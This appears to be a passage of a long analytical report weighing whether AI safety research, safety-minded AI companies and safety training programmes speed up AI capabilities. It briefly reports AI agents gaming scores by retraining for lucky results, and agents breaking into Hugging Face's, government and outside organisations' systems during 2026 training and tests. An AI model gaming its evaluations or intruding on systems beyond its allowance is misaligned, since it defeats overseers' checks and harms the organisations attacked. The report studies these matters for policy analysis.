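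This is the opposite of what happened with InstructGPT, which customers liked mainly because it did what they asked. But three tests on small models don't cover everything that customers value. Businesses will pay for a model that invents fewer facts, and they may give an agent access to their email only once it can resist prompt injection. The check also flagged only losses, so a method that made a model much better at mathematics would have passed. A study designed to detect spillovers would need to flag large gains as well.

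The system that produced these methods may matter more than the methods themselves. Little in it is specific to alignment apart from the benchmarks, so anyone who replaced them with tests of coding or mathematics would have a team of agents that reads the literature, invents training methods and improves a model overnight. Chen and colleagues also tested ways to organise such a team. Agents working on sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap without the shared forum and 23.3% with it, and 20.7% without the literature review and 29.4% with it. Each figure comes from a single run, but if the forum and the literature review do help, they would help capabilities research equally.

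Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score. A company that automates capabilities research needs to catch this kind of cheating too, so work on detecting it also helps that company.

### Can companies automate alignment research alone?

People were arguing about this before such agents existed. OpenAI's alignment plan, which Leike defended, was to use RLHF and related methods to build systems better than people at alignment research, and then use them to align their successors. One critic objected that systems able to help with alignment would also help with capabilities, and that companies would mostly use them for capabilities. The critic counted about 100 OpenAI researchers working mainly on capabilities at the time and 30 on alignment. The critic also expected that if one model doubled the speed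 of alignment research, somebody would use the plan to justify building a slightly larger one that might speed it up tenfold.

Leike had already argued that help with conceptual thinking would favour alignment, because alignment research is less mature than machine learning and still has to settle its basic concepts. The plan also assumed that a system could match human alignment researchers while being narrower, and easier to align, than a general one. The critic accepted that a system could plausibly be better at alignment than at capabilities, but doubted that companies would choose to use it for alignment.

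The August study gives some support to each side. Agents did useful alignment work at about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a human researcher, but they succeeded on problems that already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Automation helps most when a computer can score the result, which favors capabilities research.

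AI agents built for alignment research do more harm if capabilities researchers don't already have similar agents. Suppose nobody has research agents, dangerous systems are three years away, and agents built for alignment soon triple the speed of both alignment and capabilities research. Dangerous systems then arrive in one year. The field still completes three years' worth of alignment research, but lawmakers and institutions have two fewer years to prepare. Now suppose capabilities researchers already have agents, and dangerous systems are one year away. If new alignment agents double the pace of alignment research and their lessons speed up capabilities by 3%, dangerous systems arrive about 11 days sooner, and the field does nearly twice as much alignment research before then. The second case looks more like 2026, when models already help build their successors.

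A newer proposal is to improve the AI abilities that alignment research particularly needs, such as philosophy and reasoning about questions whose answers cannot be checked. Supporters want AI systems to be capable of automating safety research before they reach more dangerous milestones, and accept that some general speed-up in AI progress may be unavoidable. Wei Dai suggests that systems with better strategic judgement might recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause, though he warns that the same judgement would help a misaligned system take over.

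The main objection is that what holds back alignment research also holds back AI research. Current systems are bad at messy conceptual problems and unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and progress on either would help a company design its next model. Narrow improvements have had wider effects before. Chain-of-thought prompting, which seemed harmless, helped lead to models that train extensively on their own reasoning. Critics add that trust may be scarcer than ability. Even a brilliant AI alignment researcher is little use if people can't tell whether it is honest, so work on honesty may do as much good while adding less to AI's general capabilities.

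Supporters can answer that philosophy is further from engineering than other kinds of reasoning, and that outsiders are unlikely to outdo companies that spend billions on capability. Critics partly accept the first point. The second is hard to reconcile with the belief that companies are neglecting these abilities and that a small group could improve them quickly. If the companies have neglected such an easy gain, they will probably use it once someone shows them how.

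### Which research has the strongest evidence of spillovers

Training on human preferences still has by far the strongest evidence of making AI more capable, because raters compared the same model before and after the training and customers bought the result. Scalable oversight, together with AI feedback, comes next. The overlap between its tests and general capability is well measured, and developers have an obvious use for its methods, but nobody has shown how much those methods sped up progress. These two kinds of research account for about a quarter of the safety papers in the conference count.

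Automated alignment research ranks third. The August study shows how readily its tools could transfer, but there is no evidence that anyone has transferred them. This research could still have the largest effect, because a lesson about running research agents might speed up every project a company gives them. Interpretability and tests of dangerous abilities rank lower. GPQA's change of role and Poli and colleagues' acknowledgement show that ideas can carry over to capabilities research, but they are isolated examples with no estimate of the time saved.

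The evidence that safety research makes AI more capable is weakest for work on specific failures such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Models didn't generally become more honest as they grew, and the fixes in the August study seem to have made models slightly worse at following instructions. The most likely exceptions are fixes for problems that hold back sales, such as hallucination or prompt injection.

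## AI companies founded out of concern about AI risk

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately train more capable models, and their founders argued that this would make the arrival of powerful AI safer. Any acceleration they cause is therefore part of their strategy, so the case for these companies depends on what they do with their position.

### The argument for careful developers at the frontier

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to work at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy on policy and safety alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

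Anthropic made a fuller argument in March 2023, in a statement of its core views on AI safety. The company thought the most serious dangers might appear only in systems with near-human abilities, and that some safety methods, including debate, worked only on large models. It concluded that someone who cared about safety had to be able to build large models. Anthropic admitted that this was a difficult trade-off, because safety research must not hasten dangerous systems, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. As an example of its own conduct, it said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but released it only after the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

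Anthropic also hoped to influence other companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required it to strengthen safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Amodei wanted competitors to adopt similar policies and governments to eventually make them binding, which he called a "race to the top". Anthropic said that if alignment turned out to be extremely hard, its job would be to collect the evidence and warn others. Such a warning may be more believable from a company that would lose money by slowing down than from an outside critic.

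Joe Carlsmith made a version of this argument in 2025, when he left the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide what character and values Claude should have. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the benefits don't currently justify the risk. The only defence he accepts for trying to build it is that somebody else may do so anyway. He still considers Anthropic good in expectation, because a frontier company is well placed to show others how to test for danger, share evidence of it and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is more likely than most to do these things. He feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

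Carlsmith adds that a safety researcher can do good inside a company that does harm overall. Suppose a company adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and one of its researchers removes 0.1 points while adding 0.01 by making the company look more trustworthy. The researcher is right to join, even though the world would be better off without the company. But if a hundred people join for this reason, and the company could not have recruited or raised money without them, they share responsibility for the two points. Carlsmith acknowledges a version of this worry, that his joining might lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and wrote partly to make clear how limited his endorsement was.

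### OpenAI's decision to scale

The main charge against Anthropic's founders concerns their earlier work at OpenAI. A critic argued in September 2025 that Amodei and his colleagues sped up AI so much there that nothing they did later could make up for it. The critic relies heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

According to Hao, Amodei's safety teams wanted language models good enough to discuss human values, so people could train them with feedback. GPT-1 was too weak, so the safety researchers helped to train larger models. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so it would have time to work on safety before less careful developers caught up.

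OpenAI didn't use the lead that way. In June 2020 it began offering GPT-3 to outside developers, and some colleagues, including Amodei, complained that Altman had let them believe they had a say until it was too late. Amodei's group had also published scaling laws in January 2020. These formulas predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters, so rivals could use them to estimate how much a bigger budget would improve their models.

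The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Hao's reporting gives this some support. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, failed to persuade its leaders to pool computing power for one giant model, even after GPT-3 came out. Meta's leaders weren't interested either, and Chinese companies treated large models as one project among many. Most of these companies committed huge sums only after ChatGPT came out.

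But it isn't clear how long their hesitation would have lasted. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT, and had a working chatbot, LaMDA. Computing was also getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a model as large as GPT-3 costs a quarter as much after four years, and a company needs much less conviction to build one. A delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a much longer one.

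Early OpenAI staff argued for welcoming the acceleration because, if AI progressed slowly while chips kept improving, developers might later put a large stock of unused computing power to work all at once, leaving society little time to adjust. Christiano, in the discussion of *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, estimated that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring later milestones forward by only about half a year, because training engineers and building products and chips take time anyway. If a year close to the danger is worth twice as much as a year now, he said, the year lost now and the half-year gained later cancel out. He thought faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3 and bad since.

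This argument works for chips that already exist, but spending on AI also leads manufacturers to make more of them. Nvidia expanded production as demand rose. Altman had made the argument publicly, but he later sought investors for a massive expansion of chip manufacturing, which would create more of the unused capacity that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

Christiano thought in 2023 that OpenAI was probably bad for humanity's chances of survival, though he didn't think the case was obvious. There have since been reasons to agree with him in how the company is governed. OpenAI had a non-profit board so that its mission would come before profit. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and he was back within days. The board could legally remove him, but investors and employees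 could take away what the company needed to operate.

### What happened to Anthropic's commitments

Christiano was more favourable to Anthropic, which he thought sped up AI much less than OpenAI did and could make a more credible case that it would be safer than its competitors. On reflection he thought its expected impact was good, but the plan made him uneasy and he would not have carried it out himself. Conjecture's writers asked why he would refuse to do something he thought was beneficial. He had already given part of the answer in his comment, where he said his unease came partly from moral intuitions that a cost-benefit estimate leaves out.

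He gave his verdict when Anthropic had barely begun to sell Claude. Now that the company competes for the lead, it is harder to claim that it has had a much smaller effect on acceleration. Later in 2023 he also joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, so he isn't a neutral judge of what the company has done since.

Several people, including at least two early investors, understood Amodei to have promised that Anthropic would not push the frontier. They expected it to build strong models for research but release only models no better than those its competitors already sold. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. Nobody has published a written promise, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei broke a promise or was misunderstood. A leaked Anthropic pitch to investors in April 2023 described a plan for a model ten times as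 capable as any then available. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat competing models on most common tests.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to check because Anthropic published each version. The first three changes below come from a second critic's list, and Semafor reported the fourth.

| Original commitment | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| Manage finances so that the company could afford to pause training | Later versions left this out, and the list of changes did not mention it |
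| Define the tests for the next danger level before training models at the current one | Version 2.0 dropped this in October 2024, and Anthropic acknowledged it only in a later version |
| Protect the more dangerous models against theft by employees | Anthropic exempted some employees with access to systems that process the models in May 2025, a week before it released the first model that needed this protection |
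| Pause development if safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic dropped this in February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors |

A company that learns from experience should revise its rules, and Anthropic has said that its 2023 policy is outdated. The critic answers that honest learning would lead to stricter rules about as often as looser ones, while Anthropic's changes have consistently made it more like its competitors. That inference is reasonable, but the list of changes was meant to show broken commitments and leaves out changes in the other direction. The February change is the most damaging to the case for the company because it concerns the situation in which restraint would require a real sacrifice, whereas a developer that pauses only when it is comfortably ahead gives up little.

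Anthropic's lobbying has drawn similar criticism. In 2024, California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic opposed letting the state penalise companies before any harm was done or imminent, arguing that nobody yet knew what the best safety practices were. According to the second critic, the legislature fully accepted five of Anthropic's nine requested changes and partly accepted three. Anthropic then sent a mildly positive letter, without formally supporting the bill, to the governor, who vetoed it. The critic concedes that the other leading companies behaved worse. Carlsmith, writing as a future employee, said he would plausibly have pushed harder for regulation.

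Financial pressure could explain why companies founded out of concern about AI risk end up competing to build advanced AI, even if their founders are sincere. A frontier company needs billions of dollars of computing power, and investors are unlikely to fund it if they expect the company to withhold its products. Careful companies must therefore behave much like other companies or fall behind. People who see this happen may start another company, as has happened twice. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind after Google bought it, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Each group believed it would be the careful one, and the result was three competing companies instead of one.

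### Has Anthropic influenced its rivals?

The best early evidence of influence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies similar to Anthropic's soon after it did. Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, since the British government asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. But Anthropic had been promoting the idea to officials, so it may have been partly responsible for the request. Meta had published no such policy by mid-2024 and did not visibly lose business, which suggests that customers and investors put little pressure on companies to have one.

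Rivals copied the format, but a policy matters only if a company follows it when that is expensive. Christiano thought that policies like Anthropic's reduced risk and made an eventual pause more likely, but were no substitute for regulation. Others objected that the name "responsible scaling policy" implied that scaling could be done responsibly, which might reassure governments that would otherwise have acted. Anthropic's retreat from the pause commitment supports the critics on one point, since it shows that a voluntary rule that depends on competitors' conduct can weaken even at the company that invented it.

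OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader halt after OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, said in August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses seem to have been responses to incidents, so they show that companies will stop when something goes visibly wrong, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic's example persuaded OpenAI to be careful.

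Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks said senior employees tended to be the most worried.

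Anthropic's defenders can point out that a company with no safety staff would never have produced this warning, and that Hubinger could give it while still employed there. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was outraged that people would say this about their own product and continue to build it. Newport doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent, but thinks the dangerous ones are a narrow kind that run for days unsupervised with powerful hacking tools. In his view, the companies could stop building those with almost no loss of revenue. If he is right, Anthropic can't justify building them by its need to stay in business.

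Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. Altman agreed with him and, according to the news agency ANI, promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This is the clearest case of a rival following Anthropic's lead on something specific. It also fits Anthropic's 2023 prediction that a frontier developer's alarm would carry weight. But the alarm came late. As recently as July 2025, Amodei had said he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the claim that the technology would be impossible to control.

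Anthropic then took several steps on its own. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, evaluate its models and safety practices. In November it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and other projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so the delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer pauses.

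StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week pause would use up nearly half its lead. If the other companies also pause, everyone gains six weeks to prepare. If they don't, a less careful company may reach the next level of capability first, and AI development as a whole barely slows down.

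Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If a new model made research 20% faster, waiting 14 days would set the company back by about three days of progress per model, while waiting 60 to 90 days would set it back by 12 to 18. The shorter wait is easier for competitors to copy, which makes it a sensible choice if Anthropic hopes to set a norm, but it won't slow AI development much by itself.

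Amodei announced the delay soon after Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. UNN reported that the share price had fallen below its initial level the week before the announcement. The timing suggests that investors don't always prevent restraint, though a six-week delay is a small test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

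### How much has Anthropic accelerated AI?

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026. It also says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make that judgement.

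These percentages don't measure how much faster research goes. If coding takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times as fast, the same work takes 76% as long, so research speeds up by only about a third. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. But UNN reported in late November that a METR study had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If that result holds up, AI assistance now accounts for a large part of the company's progress.

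Even a doubling only compares Anthropic with AI help to Anthropic without it, whereas the strategic question is how a world with Anthropic differs from one without it. OpenAI and Google also use their own models for research, and would do so if Anthropic had never existed. A more relevant figure is the estimate in Astral Codex Ten that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%. Applied to the period from 2021 to the end of 2026, it implies that Anthropic brought the present level of AI forward by less than eight months, since 72 months of progress would take 80 months at 90% of the speed. The true figure could be much lower, because Anthropic was small for most of that time and its staff would have worked elsewhere.

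The 10% estimate could also be too low, because it covers only the loss of one company's own output, and a new rival also makes the others hurry. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has this effect. The leaders may be only a few months apart because each is chasing the others, so the small gap between them doesn't refute him. Anthropic was also strong early on at coding, the skill that helps most directly with building better models. In October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer, and releases like these give competitors something to match.

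Anthropic may also have delayed the AI race once. It had a version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and chose not to release it. If Claude would have caused a similar sensation, the delay was perhaps half a year. But an unknown company might not have attracted as much attention, and Claude may not have been good enough then. This is still one of the few times a safety-minded developer held back a potentially important product before any competitor had shown that it would sell.

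### An invented break-even sum

The condition from the start of the report, R > a × c, also applies to a whole company. Here a is the number of months by which the company's existence speeds up AI, and c is the risk that each of those months adds. The benefit R depends on how likely the company is to lead when AI becomes dangerous, and how much lower the risk is if it does.

All the numbers below are invented. They assume that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if one of the company's rivals leads, and that each month by which dangerous AI arrives earlier adds 0.4 percentage points. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points lower the chance of catastrophe must be when the company leads than when a rival does, for the company's existence to do no net harm.

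| Months of acceleration | Added risk | Needed if it has a 30% chance of leading | Needed if it has a 60% chance of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points | 5.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 8 | 3.2 points | 10.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 24 | 9.6 points | 32 points | 16 points |

If the company speeds up AI by four months and has a 30% chance of leading, it must reduce the risk from 25% to below about 20% whenever it leads. That is a moderate demand on a developer that takes safety seriously. If it speeds up AI by eight months, it must reduce the risk to about 14%. At two years, which is close to what the first critic believes about OpenAI, no level of care would be enough, because the required reduction would exceed the full 25%.

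The result changes a great deal if the company affects its rivals, who lead in the other 70% of cases. In the row for four months, the company needs to be 5.3 points safer than its rivals would have been without it. If rivals copy enough of its safeguards to become one point safer, that figure falls to 3 points. If competition from the company makes them cut corners and become one point more dangerous, it rises to 7.7. A company that will probably not win the race can therefore do more good or harm through its influence on others than through its own conduct. This makes the evidence about copied policies and matched pledges important, but that evidence is thin.

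The value of c is also uncertain, and people who think an extra month now is worth far more than 0.4 points will judge Anthropic much more harshly. Someone who thinks powerful AI will arrive at nearly the same time whatever Anthropic does will judge it more favorably, even if they doubt that its safeguards are much better than anyone else's.

Whether it was right to found a company is a separate question from whether the company should continue. If Anthropic's founders brought ChatGPT forward by a year while at OpenAI, closing Anthropic now would not undo that. The decision should weigh only the future acceleration that closing would prevent against the influence and the chance of leading that would be lost. Closing may prevent little acceleration if the staff and chips go to competitors. The case for closing could still become stronger if Anthropic fell too far behind to lead, if its safeguards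 became no better than its rivals', or if each month of delay became much more valuable as the danger approached.

Carlsmith thinks that such a time may come, and that Anthropic should then leave the race, campaign for restraint and publish its alignment research. He wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite commercial pressure. A reader of his post asked whether investors wouldn't just replace Amodei. Another replied that investors alone could not dismiss him, because the trust controlled three of the five board seats as of November 2024. The same reader added that a large enough majority of voting shareholders might be able to change the trust first.

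## People and money drawn into AI by concern about its risks

Donors worried about AI provided some of the money used to start OpenAI and Anthropic, and programmes that train safety researchers have since provided some of the companies' staff. The donors' money was a small part of what was spent on AI, so the people may have mattered more.

### The grant to OpenAI

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, about money for safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the foundation proposed a broader grant of $10 million a year for three years in general support. In return, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member.

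The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research.

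In its published reasoning, the foundation did not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI. It did disclose that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A blog post from the time, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI drew attention and money away from groups working directly on aligning superintelligence.

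In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress is bad, other things being equal. But he thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had done harm overall, and he judged the grant separately from that question because it had bought a role in OpenAI's early decisions. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a forum discussion, quotes his remarks.

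One commenter there thought the money had sped up AI by a tiny amount, but that people who joined OpenAI out of concern for the long-term future had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter added that most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant. Even so, the grant's effect on recruitment could matter more than the money. If the foundation's endorsement accounted for 5% of a one-year speed-up, it brought powerful AI forward by 18 days. OpenAI might have found the $30 million elsewhere, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, 33 times as much, two years later.

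### Early investors in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI that year at about $93.5 billion, so the first round was about 0.13% of the total. If AI spending doubles every year, a lasting addition of that size moves the field forward by about 17 hours. This estimate understates the round's importance, since most of the $93.5 billion went to companies that weren't trying to build general AI. But it assumes that nobody else would have provided the money.

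In 2025, Tallinn answered the complaint that a person who fears AI shouldn't invest in it. He said critics usually imply that AI would arrive much more slowly without him, but that prominent founders have no trouble raising funds and venture capitalists would most likely have backed Anthropic from the start. He allowed that investors known for their concern about safety might have helped the company recruit its first staff. He also gives away more when he is richer, and his shares in AI companies would be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations matter most.

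He nevertheless called the criticism fair from the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT), under which people should choose as if their decision also settled the decisions of everyone who reasons the same way. Suppose 12 worried donors, who all reason alike, each consider putting $10 million into a start-up. If only one refuses and a venture capitalist replaces him, the delay is one week, but if all 12 refuse, it is six months. A donor who considers only his own cheque weighs one week against the profits he could give to safety. Under FDT he weighs six months against the profits of all 12, which is more than twice as much delay for each donor's profits. The investment may still be worthwhile, but he can no longer excuse it by saying that someone else would have put in the money.

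Tallinn said that his policy, roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, did in fact correlate with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Wei Dai, who Tallinn said had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubted that the theory applies. He suspects that people's decisions have too little in common for one person's choice to determine anyone else's. Dai declined to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

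### Where graduates of safety programmes go

MATS, a research fellowship, is the largest training programme for AI safety researchers. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, gave a figure of about 446 alumni. Each recent cohort has had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

*MATS alumni impact analysis* reports on a 2024 survey answered by 72 alumni of MATS's first four cohorts, or 46% of the total. Of those who responded, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (ways to contain AI systems that may be misaligned), 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working on capabilities. The last figure amounts to one person, but the analysis quotes three alumni who chose that category. Two described jobs that involved pretraining at Anthropic, which is central to capabilities work.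 The third was helping start-ups that aim to improve AI safety, so not everyone who chose the category was working to make AI more capable.

More than half of the alumni didn't answer, and those who had moved into capabilities work may have been less willing to tell a safety programme about it. If a tenth of the alumni who didn't answer had moved into capabilities work, the true share would be about 7% instead of 1.4% or 4%. A later survey is little help here, because MATS received 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025, which is 28% if the survey went to all 446 alumni, and warned that they came mostly from its engaged and successful alumni.

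Evidence that doesn't depend on who answers a survey gives somewhat higher figures. One person looked up the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated in a quick and partly subjective count that about 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier companies outside their safety teams. A MATS staff member has said that the programme's career records show eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job, which means that about 11% of the alumni in either kind of job work on capabilities.

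None of these sources gives a reliable total for frontier companies that includes their safety teams, and the line between safety roles and other roles is blurred. A forum commenter noted that the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours seemed to list only safety-related jobs at Anthropic, but that these included a role in alignment fine-tuning. The commenter thought this role could improve AI outcomes only by making Anthropic more powerful.

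Some people leave safety-funded research to start companies that advance AI capabilities. Donors concerned about AI's risks have paid for much of the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had all worked there, founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI agents can practise tasks through reinforcement learning, and its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. People who wanted society to prepare for AI progress had partly funded the founders' years of research into what drives it. How much Mechanize speeds up that progress depends on whether AI companies would otherwise have bought or built equally good training environments, which seems likely for most of them.

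### What one hire changes

A safety programme whose graduate joins a capabilities team may have changed little. The person may have been heading for such a job anyway, or may have taken a post that an equally good applicant would have filled. The effect is larger if skilled people are scarce, because the company would otherwise have hired someone worse or left the post empty. The same reasoning applies to graduates who go into safety. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours and a year of safety internships changed his plans, so the field probably gained someone it would not otherwise have had.

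Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme trains 100 people, of whom 60 go into safety, 10 go into capabilities and 30 leave AI. Half of each of the first two groups would have ended up there anyway, so the programme moved 30 people into safety and five into capabilities. Of these, 10 in safety and three in capabilities took posts that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled, and those applicants left the field. The programme has therefore added 20 people to safety and two to capabilities.

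If 1,000 people in a field of 100,000 researchers work on safety, the 20 safety hires increase safety research by 2% and the two capabilities hires increase AI research by 0.002%. With Christiano's factor of ten for the harm of a lost month, the harm is 1% of the benefit. Each capabilities hire would have to be worth 100 average researchers to cancel the benefit.

The ratio of harm to benefit rises quickly under less favourable assumptions. It is about 17% if only the 6,000 researchers nearest the frontier affect the pace of AI and both hires join them. It is about 42% if the three displaced applicants also join rival frontier companies instead of leaving the field. The last possibility is a realistic worry, because a good engineer whom one AI company turns down can usually find work at another, whereas safety organisations have fewer posts.

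Defenders of MATS often compare only headcounts. One of them imagined a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, to which MATS added 500 people on each side. The ratio would improve from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. But an improved ratio can still mean net harm. If research output grows with headcount to the power 0.3, as in the earlier calculation about abandoned topics, capabilities research speeds up by 1.5% and safety research by 12.9%. With Christiano's factor of ten, the harm is slightly greater than the benefit. An even split would therefore roughly break even, and the recorded split of eight to one is much better.

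The same member of MATS's staff guessed that one new safety researcher of median quality offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, and thought 10 was also reasonable. Both figures are consistent with the field of 100,000 above, which gives 10 with Christiano's factor of ten and 100 with a factor of one. But these figures are for typical researchers. A handful of recruits like the people who persuaded OpenAI to build GPT-3 could outweigh a whole programme's work.

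### The dispute over recruitment

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, five times the OpenAI grant. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that many people now doing safety research would achieve more by recruiting others, because someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem nearly doubles their own lifetime impact.

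The argument works only if programmes change people's careers. Her evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked what had most influenced their career path, 60% included a programme or organisation that her team funded in their top four. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. She warns that the team found some respondents through the same organisations, and that people may have had the team's grantees in mind because the team was asking. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* also cites a Coefficient Giving survey in which over 60% named a specific project, but this appears to be the same survey, in which case it adds no independent support.

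The survey also couldn't show how many people the same programmes had sent elsewhere, because it covered only people who had stayed in the field or seemed likely to enter it. Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) lists sending people elsewhere among the criticisms of rapid recruitment, along with producing more researchers than there are jobs and bringing in people who defer too much to others. Kidd called these concerns real and important.

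Bergal thinks capacity-building can do harm, for instance by misrepresenting ideas to the public or empowering people who make things worse, and cites Bankman-Fried's actions as a substantial harm. She still judges the total effect to be very positive. A critic replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came out of early work to spread concern about AI, and that anyone who counts them should conclude that such work has probably been very harmful so far.

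Habryka found that plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for its long public record of warning about the danger and for being one of the few places people turn to understand it. Another defender doubted that a slower world would have used the extra time well, since it would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them. Both replies hold only if warnings about AI have done a good deal to help people prepare, which is even harder to measure than acceleration.

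Habryka's main complaint was that some kinds of capacity-building are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. The bad kinds mostly steer people towards places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. The good kinds put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He called this a rough summary of how he tells them apart, and it is hard to apply to a programme like MATS, which does both. In MATS's 2025 survey, alumni most often credited the programme with better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30), which a pretraining team values as much as a safety team does.

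Bergal advises judging particular projects by whom they affect and how, which is compatible with Habryka's distinction. They disagree mainly about how large the harmful part has been. A funder could get better evidence by tracking everyone a programme accepts, including those who stop answering surveys, and comparing them with applicants it narrowly rejected.

### What safety researchers consider their mistakes

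*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was whether the AI safety community had made big mistakes.

| Mistake | Interviewees who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic into existence | 5 |
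| Deferring to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
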